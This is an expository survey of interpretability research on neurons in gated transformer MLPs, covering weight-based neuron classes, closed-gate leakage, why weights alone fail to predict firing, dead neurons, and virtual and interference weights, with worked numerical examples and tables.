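Gerstner and Schütze applied their method to 12 gated models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, with 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-3B, which they treat as representative, about 25 per cent of neurons are input manipulators, and the share reaches 50 per cent in layers 7 to 11 of 28. More than 80 per cent of the input manipulators are conditional enrichment neurons. Late layers have few input manipulators, and those are often proportional change or depletion neurons.

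The proportions vary between models. In OLMo-7B, input manipulators make up 45 per cent of all neurons:

| Class in OLMo-7B, with atypical neurons included | Neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal output | 192,377 | 54.6% |
| Conditional enrichment | 122,347 | 34.7% |
| Proportional change | 23,942 | 6.8% |
| Conditional depletion | 12,483 | 3.5% |
| Depletion | 847 | 0.2% |
| Enrichment | 260 | 0.1% |

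The trend with depth is more consistent. In all 12 models, the median of cos(w_in, w_out) is positive in the early layers and negative at the end. The first layer varies a lot between models, and some models, including OLMo, also have a group of conditional depletion neurons in the middle. Almost no neuron has a cosine close to 1 or −1, so even the clearest input manipulators write something a little different from what they read. For example, a neuron that reads "Ireland" might write "Dublin". This is why Gerstner and Schütze prefer "enrichment" to a word like "amplification".

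Older models without gates look different. Gerstner and Schütze report that the GPT-2 neurons that fit their description of depletion are mostly in the earlier layers. Other researchers found neurons in the early layers of OPT, a ReLU model from Meta, that detect a particular token and then suppress it. That finding came from recorded activations, so the weights of those neurons may not fit the description of depletion.

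*Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* partially supports the contrast. In the ungated models trained for that study, nearly all early neurons had output weights that opposed their reading weights, and neurons with aligned weights became common only in the second half. But in the smallest GPT-2, the share of opposed neurons rose with depth, and in the gated OLMo-1B, opposed neurons were already the majority about a quarter of the way through. These counts include every neuron with a negative cosine, however small, so they are not directly comparable with classes based on a threshold of 0.5. Still, they suggest that where depletion occurs depends on more than whether a model has gates.

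The method's advantage is that it gives every neuron a class. When Gerstner and Schütze applied the roles from *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, such as prediction and suppression, to OLMo-7B, only 2,735 neurons, under 1 per cent, qualified for one. The method is also fast. Calculating the cosines takes less than a minute per model on one graphics processor, whereas recording the texts that activate each neuron most strongly took them about 25 hours. However, a class is a much less specific description than a list of tokens or passages. "Conditional enrichment" applies to 122,347 neurons in OLMo-7B and doesn't indicate what any of them enriches.

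### Double checking

In most of the neurons, the gate and input weights are nearly at right angles, but this doesn't necessarily mean that a typical neuron reads two unrelated things. When Gerstner and Schütze examined individual neurons, they often found that both reading vectors detected the same concept, which they call double checking.

A neuron's two reading vectors, w_gate and w_in, can be at right angles to each other and still both be similar to a third vector. Suppose w_gate is (1, 0), w_in is (0, 1), and the direction (1, 1) represents a concept. The cosine between the two reading vectors is 0, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with the concept's direction.

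This arrangement can make a neuron more selective. On the input (1, 1), the double-checking neuron has an activation of 0.73, and so does a single-direction neuron that uses (1, 0) for both its gate and its input weights. If the input is instead (1, −1), which represents another concept with the same first entry, the single-direction neuron's activation is still 0.73. The double-checking neuron's activation changes to −0.73, so only that neuron responds differently to the two concepts.

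Gerstner and Schütze describe the benefit as a smaller region of positive activation, covering a quarter of the plane instead of half. This would be exactly right if Swish were zero for negative inputs. But Swish is slightly negative there, so two negative dot products also give a small positive activation, such as 0.27 for both neurons at (−1, −1). The general point still holds for strong activations.

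In neuron 4180 in layer 29 of OLMo-7B, the two reading vectors have a cosine of −0.03, about what we would expect from unrelated vectors, yet "here" is near the top of both projected token lists. The neuron promotes "there", and its largest recorded activation came in the phrase "here or", just before "there". It is classified by its cosines as an orthogonal output neuron, meaning one that writes something it does not read, even though "here" and "there" are related in meaning.

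Geometric similarity is therefore an unreliable guide to similarity of meaning. Vectors at right angles may detect the same concept, and vectors for different concepts, such as "Ireland" and "Dublin", may have a high cosine. The cosines alone cannot identify double checking either, because two unrelated reading vectors would also be nearly at right angles. The token lists were needed to show that both of this neuron's reading vectors detect "here".

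### Enrichment neurons with closed gates

The class names describe what a neuron does when its gate value is positive. When the value is negative, the gate is "closed", but Swish still outputs a small negative number. In the earlier example of conditional enrichment, changing the input from (1, 2) to (−1, 2) closes the gate. The activation is then −0.27 × 2 = −0.54, so the enrichment neuron removes some of what it reads, lowering the "review" entry from 2 to 1.46.

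In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) examined ten gated models and found that 62 to 83 per cent of gates were closed at a given token. They classified neurons as "strengthening" or "weakening", newer names for the two sides of the scheme, by the sign of the match between input and output weights. They then measured damping, which is how much less an MLP layer writes along the previous layer's output because that output is present in the stream. Strengthening neurons with closed gates accounted for 71 to 140 per cent of the damping. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because strengthening neurons with open gates counteract the damping.

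To test this, they zeroed the values that pass through closed gates, one MLP layer at a time. In Llama-3.2-1B, this reduced average damping from 0.497 to −0.032. The value that leaks through each closed gate is small, but together these leaks seem to be the main reason the layers counteract what the previous layer wrote. Many of the model's neurons are labelled "enrichment", which would hardly lead us to expect this damping.

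The reversal can affect almost every neuron in a layer. *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* reports that only one neuron in 200 in the first layer of OLMo-1B has output weights that oppose its input weights, yet the measured average effect on real text opposed what the neuron reads for all but one in 200. In the ungated models trained for the same study at the two larger sizes, the sign predicted from the weights matched the measured effect for 96 to 99 per cent of neurons. For gated models, agreement rose to 90 to 92 per cent when contributions made while gates were closed were removed, so the gates explain most of the difference.

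Gerstner and Schütze's own recordings from OLMo-7B point to the same problem. They found a strong negative correlation between a neuron's cos(w_in, w_out) and how often its gate is open, so the neurons whose weights look most like enrichment tend to have closed gates most often. The cosine still correctly describes what such a neuron does when its gate is open, but an open gate may be the exception in ordinary text.

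### What the classes might be for

Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the classes correspond to different stages of a model's processing. Earlier research had found that when a model recalls a fact, its early layers gather information related to the fact's subject. Conditional enrichment neurons are most common in roughly these layers, and they write directions related to those they read. Depletion neurons, which are mostly near the end of the model, might remove information the model does not need for predicting the next token.

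Individual neurons provide only limited support for this idea. A few neurons in layer 4 of OLMo-7B fit it. One activates on "Ireland", and when Gerstner and Schütze compared its three weight vectors with the model's input embeddings, "Ireland" was among the top tokens for all three. Others activate on "Egypt", "Italy" or "Thailand" and have related words among their top tokens. But Gerstner and Schütze chose these neurons because they looked interesting, and did only what they call a "quick and dirty" analysis of most of them.

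They chose the neurons for their six main case studies, one for each class, by a clearer procedure, but it favoured neurons that were easy to interpret. They considered only prediction and suppression neurons, and in most classes took the one with the highest kurtosis. All six neurons are in the last four of OLMo-7B's 32 layers. The conditional enrichment neuron, which promotes "well" after "Oh", is therefore far from the layers where its class is most common.

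Even with this selection, a neuron's class did not always make its behaviour obvious. The enrichment neuron simply promotes "review" when the stream already contains it, for instance on the line break after the description of an e-book. The conditional depletion neuron is harder to interpret. It detects words like "today" and "nowadays" together with the absence of "these", and promotes "these", probably because of the phrase "these days". As its class implies, it removes a direction it reads, but that direction is "not these", so removing it promotes "these".

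The proportional change neuron promotes "when" after "at" in sentences that call for "at once". Gerstner and Schütze found the odd phrase "at when" in an online text that looked like a machine-made paraphrase, with "when" in place of "once". They suspect that the model saw similar text in training. The neuron's weights indicate that it links time words to "when", but they needed the passages that activate it to find this possible explanation.

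Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge most of these limits. They studied neurons one at a time, chose cases they expected to be interpretable, and offered their readings only as possible interpretations. They intend the method to complement others, and their case studies use it alongside token lists and recorded activations. In the 2025 paper, they left testing the proposed roles of enrichment and depletion to future ablation experiments.

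## Why the weights do not determine when a neuron fires

A neuron's reading weights determine how it responds to any given input vector, but the text and the earlier parts of the model determine which vectors it receives. Whether it fires at a given position depends on dot products w · x, where w is one of its reading vectors and x is the residual stream at that position. The vector x is the sum of the current token's embedding, the information that attention heads have brought from earlier tokens, and the outputs of earlier MLP layers. If we copied a neuron into another layer without changing its weights, it would compute the same function but could fire on completely different text.

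### What attention brings from other tokens

Apart from normalization, which rescales everything together, a neuron's input x is a sum. Its dot product with the neuron's weights w is therefore also a sum, with one contribution from the token embedding, one from each attention head and one from each neuron in the layers below. So the same neuron can fire on a token in one context and stay off on the same token in another. Suppose w is (1, 0) and the embedding of "early" is (0.2, 1), which contributes 0.2. If the previous word is "as" and an attention head therefore adds (2, 0), the total is 2.2 and a ReLU neuron fires. If the head adds (−1, 0) in another context, the total is −0.8 and the neuron stays off.

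Without attention, a neuron in the first layer could receive only one vector for each token in the vocabulary, or one for each combination of token and position in models that add position vectors. A researcher could then calculate all its possible activations from the model's weights. Attention makes the input depend on the whole preceding text, so there are many more possible inputs to calculate. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion sequences of just two tokens.

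In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) traced which attention heads activate particular neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of ungated models. They chose neurons in the last few layers whose output vectors closely matched the embedding of a single token, such as "as". For each neuron, they took the 20 of 10,000 prompts that activated it most. They scored every earlier attention head by the dot product of the head's output with the neuron's input weights. A head counted as active on a prompt if its score was more than two standard deviations above the average.

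One attention head was active when the neuron for "as" fired in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", but not when the same neuron fired in "such as" or "so long as". In GPT-2 Large, one head was active when the neuron for "number" fired in rankings, as in "peaked at number one", and another was active when it fired in phrases like "mobile number" and "passport number". A researcher could learn from the output weights that these neurons promote "as" and "number", but the contexts that make them fire depend on other parts of the model.

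To test the pattern beyond the clearest cases, Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 describe when each head was active, then predict from the description alone whether it would be active on new prompts. In GPT-2 Large, the average score was 0.575, where guessing would give about 0.5, so many of the descriptions can't have been much use. GPT-4 did especially badly with heads that respond to a repeated phrase, because each prompt repeated a different one.

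They also zeroed individual heads. In all three sizes of GPT-2, this reduced the probability of the neuron's token more on prompts where the head had been active than on prompts where it had not. The drops were small, though, and other heads may have done the same job or taken it over. The experiment is therefore better evidence that attention passes context to these neurons than that one head decides whether a neuron fires. It also covered only prompts that activated the neurons strongly.

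### Why a cosine is not a correlation

A gated neuron's activation is positive when its gate value w_gate · x and its input value w_in · x have the same sign, and negative when the signs differ. The signs can be expected to match when the cosine between w_gate and w_in is high, but only for certain input distributions. Gerstner and Schütze's rough guess about the usual sign of an activation depends on this expectation.

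Assume for now that x averages to zero over a body of text. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of x, in which the entry in row j and column k is the average of x_j times x_k. The diagonal entries are the variances of the stream's entries, and the others measure how pairs of entries vary together. Writing the dot products as matrix products, where ᵀ turns a column into a row, gives

average of (w_gate · x)(w_in · x) = average of w_gateᵀ x xᵀ w_in = w_gateᵀ Σ w_in

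The weights are constants, so the average applies only to x xᵀ, and the average of x xᵀ is Σ. The same step gives the variances of the two values, and dividing by their standard deviations gives the correlation:

correlation = w_gateᵀ Σ w_in / √( (w_gateᵀ Σ w_gate)(w_inᵀ Σ w_in) )

If Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the multiple cancels and the formula becomes the cosine of w_gate and w_in. The inputs then have the same variance in every direction. No other Σ makes the correlation equal the cosine for every pair of vectors. For any two entries of the stream, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, so the entries must have a covariance of 0. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) also have a cosine of 0. Their dot products with x have a covariance equal to the difference between the two entries' variances, so those variances must be equal.

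For a worked example, let w_gate = (1, 0) and w_in = (0.8, 0.6), which have a cosine of 0.8, and let

Σ = [[1, −2], [−2, 9]]

Then Σ w_in is (0.8 − 1.2, −1.6 + 5.4), or (−0.4, 3.8). The table compares this result with the result for a round cloud. The last row assumes Gaussian inputs, for which two mean-zero values with correlation ρ have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

| | Σ = identity | Σ = [[1, −2], [−2, 9]] |
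|---|---|---|
| Covariance of gate and input values | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Variance of gate value | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of input value | 1 | 1.96 |
| Correlation | 0.8 | −0.29 |
| Same sign | 80% | 41% |

w_in gives more weight to the first entry, but the second entry varies three times as much, so it has more influence on the input value. The second entry also tends to be negative when the first is positive, so the correlation changes sign. A researcher who had only the weights would expect a mostly positive activation and would be wrong for most of these inputs.

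The cosine can be misleading even when the inputs are less uneven than this. The vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) also have a cosine of 0.8. If the two entries of the stream are uncorrelated and the second has nine times the variance of the first, the covariance of the two dot products is 9 × 1 − 1 × 9 = 0. More generally, if two vectors have a positive cosine c, their dot products with the stream can be uncorrelated once the variance in one direction is (1 + c)/(1 − c) times the variance in another. For a cosine of 0.5, that ratio is 3. With the right Σ, the dot products for any two reading vectors can have any correlation between −1 and 1, unless the vectors lie along the same line.

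The average input is a second unknown. The average of a real residual stream need not be zero, and it shifts both the gate value and the input value. If the same two reading vectors are applied to a round Gaussian cloud with variance 1 centred on (1, −3), the gate value averages 1 and the input value averages 0.8 − 1.8 = −1. Their correlation is still 0.8, as the cosine predicts, but their signs match in only about 32 per cent of cases (16 per cent both positive and 16 per cent both negative). In about 68 per cent, the gate value is positive and the input value is negative.

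### The "again" neuron

Neuron 31.9634 in OLMo-7B (neuron 9634 in layer 31, the last layer, counting from zero) shows how wrong a prediction from weights can be. Its output vector is close to the unembedding vector of "again". In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze first look at the neuron's weights. Both reading vectors correspond to "minus again", the opposite of the output vector's direction, and the cosine between the two reading vectors is 0.72. If the inputs were Gaussian, centred on zero and equally spread in all directions, the gate and input values would have the same sign about 75 per cent of the time.

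The GLUScope tool sorts a neuron's recorded activations into four groups by the signs of the gate and input values. For each group, it gives the frequency, the average and extreme values, and the 16 texts with the most extreme values. The recordings come from 45,734 texts in OLMo's training data, each cut to at most 1,024 tokens. The table shows the results for neuron 31.9634.

| Gate value | Input value | Share of cases | Effect on "again" | Texts with the strongest activations |
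|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | 67.7% | lowers it | the next token is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| negative | negative | 17.34% | raises it | "again" is the next token or a plausible one, as after "once" |
| positive | positive | 15% together with the row below | raises it | no obvious pattern |
| negative | positive | 15% together with the row above | lowers it | no obvious pattern |

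The signs matched in at most 32 per cent of cases. The input value was negative in about 85 per cent of cases, so it was not centred on zero. These proportions are close to those in the example with the shifted cloud. If most of the remaining 15 per cent had two positive values, the correlation could still be about as high as the cosine implies, and the prediction would have failed mainly because of the average input. Whichever explanation is right, the missing information is about the inputs.

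The second row shows the activations that matter most for "again". When "again" is already weakly present in the stream, both dot products are negative. The gate outputs a small negative value even when closed, and multiplying this by the other negative dot product gives a positive activation, which adds more of "again". Gerstner and Schütze's 2025 classification makes this a depletion neuron, one that removes what it reads, but here it strengthens "again".

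These activations are small, at most 1.58, while the neuron's activations overall range from −5.12 to 3.48. Swish never goes below about −0.28, so an activation of 1.58 with a negative gate value requires an input value with an absolute value of at least 5.7. A tool that kept only the largest positive and negative activations would have missed this behaviour. The largest positive activation occurs on the word "door" in a sentence that continues with "often", and the next largest occurs on the final "es" of "volcanoes".

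Gerstner and Schütze (2025) offer two hypotheses about what the other activations are for. The neuron might make "again" less likely before "meanwhile" or "instead" so that the model doesn't predict a similar adverb by mistake. The positive activations on unrelated words might correct errors caused by superposition. Some text may accidentally push the stream towards "minus again", and the neuron would push it back. The first hypothesis applies only to the strongest activations, because the most common combination covers two-thirds of all tokens and few of those can come before "meanwhile".

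The two papers describe this neuron with opposite signs, which makes them easy to misread. The 2025 paper reverses both w_in and w_out, and this leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged:

| | 2025 paper | *GLUScope* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| cos(w_gate, w_in) | −0.72 | +0.72 |
| Direction of w_out | "minus again" | "again" |
| Activation expected from the weights | mostly negative | mostly positive |
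| Most common activation | positive | negative |
| Extreme activations | +5.12 and −3.48 | −5.12 and +3.48 |

In both papers, the prediction from the weights was wrong and the most common activation lowered "again".

One neuron can show that inferring firing from weights can fail, but not how often it does. Gerstner and Schütze chose this neuron because it had the most concentrated token list among depletion neurons of its kind, so it is not a random sample. The dataset behind GLUScope has the same counts for every neuron in OLMo-7B, so a wider test is possible.

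### Neurons that never fire

A neuron's weights may specify a response that ordinary text never triggers. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) looked for such "dead" neurons in OPT, Meta's family of ReLU models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. A ReLU neuron outputs exactly zero when it is off, so they checked whether each neuron ever gave a nonzero output on more than 20 million tokens from sources including Wikipedia, Reddit, computer code, legal texts and medical abstracts.

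In some layers of the largest model, more than 70 per cent of the neurons never fired. All the dead neurons were in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them. In the layers with the most dead neurons, the remaining neurons also fired least often. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers detect simple patterns, such as particular words, and that a large model has enough neurons to give many of these patterns their own neuron. Such a neuron would be off most of the time.

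The weights alone don't identify dead neurons, because whether a neuron fires also depends on its inputs. A neuron in OPT adds a bias b to the dot product of its input weights w and its input, and fires if the result is positive. If the inputs have mean μ and covariance Σ, the result has mean w · μ + b and standard deviation √(wᵀ Σ w). If that mean is 5.5 standard deviations below zero and the values are Gaussian, we would expect less than one firing in 20 million tokens. The weights include w and b, but μ and Σ depend on the text and the rest of the model. A dead neuron still has an output vector, so vocabulary projection gives it a token list.

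"Dead" may be too strong a word, because the neurons might respond to patterns too rare to appear in the collection, as Voita and colleagues point out. If the tokens were independent samples, a neuron that never fired in 20 million of them would be unlikely to have a firing rate above about one in 7 million. But a neuron that fired once in 10 million tokens would still fire 100 times in a billion. A kind of text missing from the collection could also activate it far more often, so recorded activations can't prove that a neuron would never fire.

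Voita and colleagues found neurons that fired only at the first few positions of a text, whatever it was about. They then searched for neurons whose firing depended on position and found several kinds. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten such neurons fire in different ranges of positions and together cover the whole length of the text. A list of tokens would not reveal these neurons, but a researcher could in principle find them by comparing their reading weights with the learned position vectors that OPT adds to the residual stream.

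The finding doesn't carry over directly to gated models, where the activation is almost never exactly zero. The closest equivalent is a neuron whose gate value is usually negative. *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* follows these neurons through the training of OLMo-1B. After 4 billion training tokens, the gate value was negative on average for 18 per cent of neurons in the first quarter of the layers. By the end of training, the share was 84 per cent. These neurons are not necessarily dead, because a gate with a negative average can still open on some inputs. Even neurons with closed gates are not inactive, since the small values they let through can have a large combined effect, as Dam and Gopalakrishnan found. Whether gated models have neurons whose gates stay closed on all ordinary text is still unknown.

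The change during training also made the weights a worse guide to what the neurons did. Early in OLMo-1B's training, the sign of w_in · w_out matched the sign of the neuron's measured effect for 80 per cent of neurons in the early layers. By the end, it matched for only 17 per cent. A small gated model trained from scratch showed the same decline. A control model with ReLU gates, which let nothing through when closed, kept 97 per cent agreement on average.

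### What the weights reveal about firing

The weights do carry some information about how often a neuron fires. Gerstner and Schütze found that in OLMo-7B, cos(w_in, w_out) is negatively correlated with how often a neuron's gate is open. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues, reports a similar pattern in ungated models, where most of the neurons that fire very often have nearly opposite input and output weights. In both kinds of model, a researcher could therefore use the weights to guess better than chance which neurons are active most often.

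The result for the gated model is surprising because whether a gate is open depends only on w_gate and x, and the cosine of w_in and w_out includes neither. The neuron's arithmetic can't produce the correlation, so it must come from regularities that training creates between a neuron's weights and its inputs. Why training creates them is unclear. To use the correlation as a weight-only test, a researcher would first have to record activations in at least some models to measure its strength and check whether it holds in each layer.

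Even if a cosine correctly indicated that a neuron's gate is open on 30 per cent of tokens, it would not indicate which tokens. A token list from the reading weights is more useful for that, and some neurons depend so little on context that such a list could be nearly sufficient. In the largest OPT model, Voita and colleagues found 5,351 neurons that detect a small group of tokens, usually forms of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". Each of these neurons fires at least 95 per cent of the time when one of its tokens is present, and those tokens account for at least 95 per cent of its firings. But these neurons are a small share of the model's more than two million, and finding them required recorded activations.

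A more serious objection is that the model's file also contains the weights of every earlier component, which together determine x for any given text. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) takes the dot product of a neuron's input weights with the output vector of each earlier neuron. Most of these dot products are close to zero, so the weights alone rule out a large influence from most earlier neurons, unless their activations vary enormously.

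For the others, influence depends on the earlier neuron's activation as well as the dot product. If an earlier neuron has activation c and output vector u, it contributes c (w · u) to the later neuron's dot product, apart from normalization. The study measures the earlier neuron's influence by how much this contribution varies across inputs, which depends on both the size of w · u and the standard deviation of c. Suppose one earlier neuron has a dot product of 0.5 and an activation with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has a dot product of 0.1 and an activation with a standard deviation of 2. Their contributions have standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.2, so the second neuron has four times the influence even though its dot product is one fifth as large.

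We could try to work out the missing standard deviation from the weights of earlier layers, but how much a neuron in those layers varies depends on its own inputs, which depend on still earlier neurons and attention heads. At the bottom are the token embeddings, which are known exactly, but how often each token occurs and what comes before it depend on the text.

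## How many connections visible in the weights matter on real text

The dot product of an earlier neuron's output vector u and a later neuron's reading vector w measures how strongly the first neuron feeds the second directly. Researchers call it a virtual weight because the model's file contains the two vectors but not their product. Replacing w with a token's unembedding vector gives the virtual weight used as a score in vocabulary projection, and replacing u with a token's embedding shows how strongly that token feeds the later neuron directly.

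A large virtual weight may have no effect, for instance because the first neuron is rarely active. It may also be large only as a side effect of superposition.

### Why some connections are large by accident

A model with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a 256-dimensional residual stream has 16.8 million virtual weights from input tokens to output tokens. The embedding and unembedding matrices together contain only 2.1 million numbers, so training cannot set each virtual weight separately. A change that strengthens one useful connection also alters many others.

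Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study this effect in very small networks. A simple case has five features, a two-dimensional stream, and the task of copying each feature to its own output. The ideal virtual weights are 1 from each feature to its own output and 0 to the other four. With only two dimensions, the best the network can do may be to space five directions evenly around a circle and use them for both writing and reading. The virtual weights are then the cosines of the angles between the directions:

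| Connection | Angle | Ideal weight | Actual weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the feature's own output | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| To the two nearest features | 72° | 0 | 0.31 |
| To the two farthest features | 144° | 0 | −0.81 |

One of the unwanted weights is nearly as large as the wanted one, but whether it does any harm depends on which features occur together. Suppose the network subtracts 0.31 from each output and then applies a ReLU. If only the first feature is active, its own output is 0.69 and the other four are zero, so the unwanted weights have no effect. If the first and third features are both active, their outputs are both 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 before the ReLU, which is negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero. The second feature lies between them, and its output is 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31. The network therefore outputs only the second feature, which is absent. This would add little to the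 network's total error if the first and third features almost never occurred together.

Olah and colleagues call such unwanted connections interference weights and define them in two ways. The first definition compares a weight with its ideal value, so the −0.81 above is interference whatever the inputs are. The second, which depends on the data, counts a weight as interference if removing it lowers the loss (the model's average prediction error) or leaves it unchanged.

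In a more complex toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size cut-off could separate them. Olah and colleagues describe these results as very preliminary. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a method that learns to rank the toy model's virtual weights by importance. Setting the lowest-ranked weights to zero lowered the model's loss, which supports the idea that some of the weights are harmful.

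### What carries over to ordinary neurons

The best measurements in language models come from models trained to have mostly zero weights, or from transcoders, rather than from ordinary neurons. A transcoder is a wider layer trained to imitate an MLP layer, with few of its units active at once. Each unit, called a feature, has one reading vector and one output vector, like a ReLU neuron, but is more likely to have a single meaning. Researchers prefer them to ordinary neurons because a connection between two polysemantic neurons could serve any of the neurons' meanings, or none, which makes it hard to judge.

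The same geometric argument applies to neurons, which outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream they share, so some of their virtual weights should also be large by chance. The percentages in the rest of this section may not apply to neurons, both because a gated neuron is almost never fully off, so its connections are rarely unused, and because a transcoder only approximates its MLP layer.

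*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* describes many transcoder features as close to ordinary neurons ("neurons in disguise") and others as combinations of several neurons. For example, some features in layer 22 of a Gemma model respond specifically to "red", and their weights are close to combinations of the weights of polysemantic neurons. If a feature's output vector is the sum of several neurons' output vectors, its virtual weight to any later unit is the sum of those neurons' virtual weights to that unit. Large connections from individual neurons could therefore cancel in the feature, and small ones could add up.

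### WeightLens: outliers checked by a forward pass

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, use virtual weights to describe transcoder features. Their method, WeightLens, assumes that a connection is meaningful only if it is much stronger than the others. For each feature, it works in three steps:

1. It takes the dot product of the feature's reading vector with every token embedding. Tokens become candidates if their score is an outlier, more than 4 standard deviations from the mean in GPT-2 and 4.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.
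2. It compares the reading vector with the output vectors of all features in earlier layers. If a connection is more than 3 standard deviations from the mean, the tokens that describe the earlier feature become candidates too.
3. It runs the model on each candidate token without any context and keeps only the tokens that activate the feature.

Because of the last step, WeightLens is not strictly a weight-only method, though it needs no body of text. The outlier rule alone would let through many accidental connections. The Gemma transcoders have about 16,000 features per layer. If a feature's virtual weights from one earlier layer followed a normal distribution, about 22 would be more than 3 standard deviations above the mean by chance. Across all earlier layers, a feature in layer 20 would have more than 400 such connections.

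One Gemma feature in layer 20 activates on forms of the word "all", but the embeddings that best match its reading vector are those of "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente". None of these tokens activates the feature, so the third step removes them. The feature also has a very strong connection from a layer-18 feature whose best-matching tokens are "All", "all" and "ALL". On the prompt "The team completed all", the layer-18 feature was one of the two largest contributors to the layer-20 feature's activation. The layer-20 feature's reading vector therefore gave a misleading list of tokens but a correct connection to an earlier feature.

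WeightLens produced a validated description for 58.8 per cent of features in GPT-2, 32.7 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the threshold was lower for GPT-2 and different groups trained the transcoders. In Gemma and Llama, the share falls in the middle layers, where many features depend on context, and partly recovers in later layers.

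The weights may be informative even when they yield no description. A layer 3 feature in Gemma activates on Python code that draws graphs. It has a strong connection from an earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted". The connection looks sensible, but neither word alone activates the layer 3 feature. WeightLens therefore rejects both words and keeps only "receptor", which activates the feature. Golimblevskaia and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell without running the model on text whether the connection to "plots" is meaningful.

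They compared the validated descriptions with two sets of descriptions that language models had written from activating passages. One set came from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features. The other came from MaxAct*, which samples 15 of the 1,000 passages that activate a feature most strongly. The table shows their average scores over ten layers of Gemma, with about 250 features per layer. Every score has a maximum of 1.

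| Measure | Question | WeightLens | Neuronpedia | MaxAct* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Do sentences written to fit the description activate the feature? | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Responsiveness | Does real text that fits the description activate it more than other text? | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Purity | Does it activate only on text that fits? | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Faithfulness | Does changing its activation change the model's output as described? | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

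WeightLens had the highest clarity and the lowest purity in all ten layers. This result is to be expected from its third step, which tests whether a token activates a feature without any context. A token that passes is useful for writing a sentence that activates the feature, but the test cannot find other text that also activates it. The weight-based descriptions therefore tend to identify some causes of activation correctly and omit others. The faithfulness scores are too low to favour any method. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suspect this is because other features compensate when only one is changed.

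When WeightLens failed to describe a feature, the Neuronpedia description also tended to be poor. This suggests that both methods work well for features that respond to a particular token and poorly for features that depend on context. When the weights don't yield a good description, a list of activating passages may not yield one either.

The same group built CircuitLens, which runs the model on text, to describe context-dependent features. For each passage that activates a feature, it calculates which earlier tokens contributed through which attention heads, hides the rest of the passage, and groups passages with similar contributors. One feature in layer 21 responds to the word "on" and to certain verbs, and analysis with CircuitLens showed that it helps to produce phrases like "the basis of" and "based on". When CircuitLens drew passages from 2.3 billion tokens of text, its descriptions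 of layer 4 features had a clarity of 0.81, against 0.55 for MaxAct*. In layer 12, which has the fewest features that respond to a particular token, the scores were only 0.27 and 0.17.

### Reweighting connections by how often they are used

Another way to deal with interference is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how much the two features are active together. Researchers at Anthropic did this in their work on circuit tracing, which maps how a model's features influence one another. For a source feature with activation a_s, a target feature with activation a_t, and a virtual weight V between them, they used two measures:

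expected residual attribution = V × average of a_s, counted as zero wherever the target is off

target-weighted version = V × (average of a_s a_t) / (average of a_t)

Suppose a source feature has an activation of 1 on ten of 1,000 tokens. Its virtual weight to target A is 0.9, but A is never active on those ten tokens. Its virtual weight to target B is 0.2, and B has an activation of 1 on 16 tokens, including eight of the ten. Both measures are zero for A. For B, the first is 0.2 × 8/1,000 = 0.0016 and the second is 0.2 × 0.008/0.016 = 0.1. B therefore ranks above A on both measures, although its virtual weight is less than a quarter of A's.

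In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) report that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku joined features that were never active together in millions of tokens. This pointed to interference but didn't prove it. If the virtual weight V for target A were −0.9, the connection might be the reason that A was never active with the source, yet both measures would still be zero. Golimblevskaia and colleagues note that the reweighted values often differ greatly from the virtual weights. Because the reweighted values also depend on the text, a different collection of text could change which connections look important.

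### Effectiveness and helpfulness

To measure directly what individual connections do, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 1,024 ReLU neurons and 2.9 million parameters, then replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features. They computed all 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and output scores, including those that pass through attention. Because the model has only one layer, no feature feeds another, so the results cover connections from tokens to features and from both to the output, but not connections between neurons in different layers.

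They scored the connections in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. For a weight w that leads to the score of a single token, it is

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p (1 − p)

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability that the model gives the target token. The average covers about 537 million tokens of text. Only w² comes from the weights. A large weight to a token that is never plausible when the source is active has little effect, because raising a tiny probability leaves it tiny. For example, let s be 1. A weight of 3 to a token with a probability of 0.00001 then has an effectiveness of 0.000045, while a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 has 0.08, almost 1,800 times as much.

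Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the researchers remove the weight, so it is negative for a harmful weight. With s = 1, removing w changes the loss at one position by log(1 − p(1 − e^(−w))), plus w if the target is the next token. For the weight of 1 in the example, the loss falls by 0.135 when the target doesn't come next and rises by 0.865 when it does. That weight is helpful if the target comes next at more than 13.5 per cent of the positions where it has this probability.

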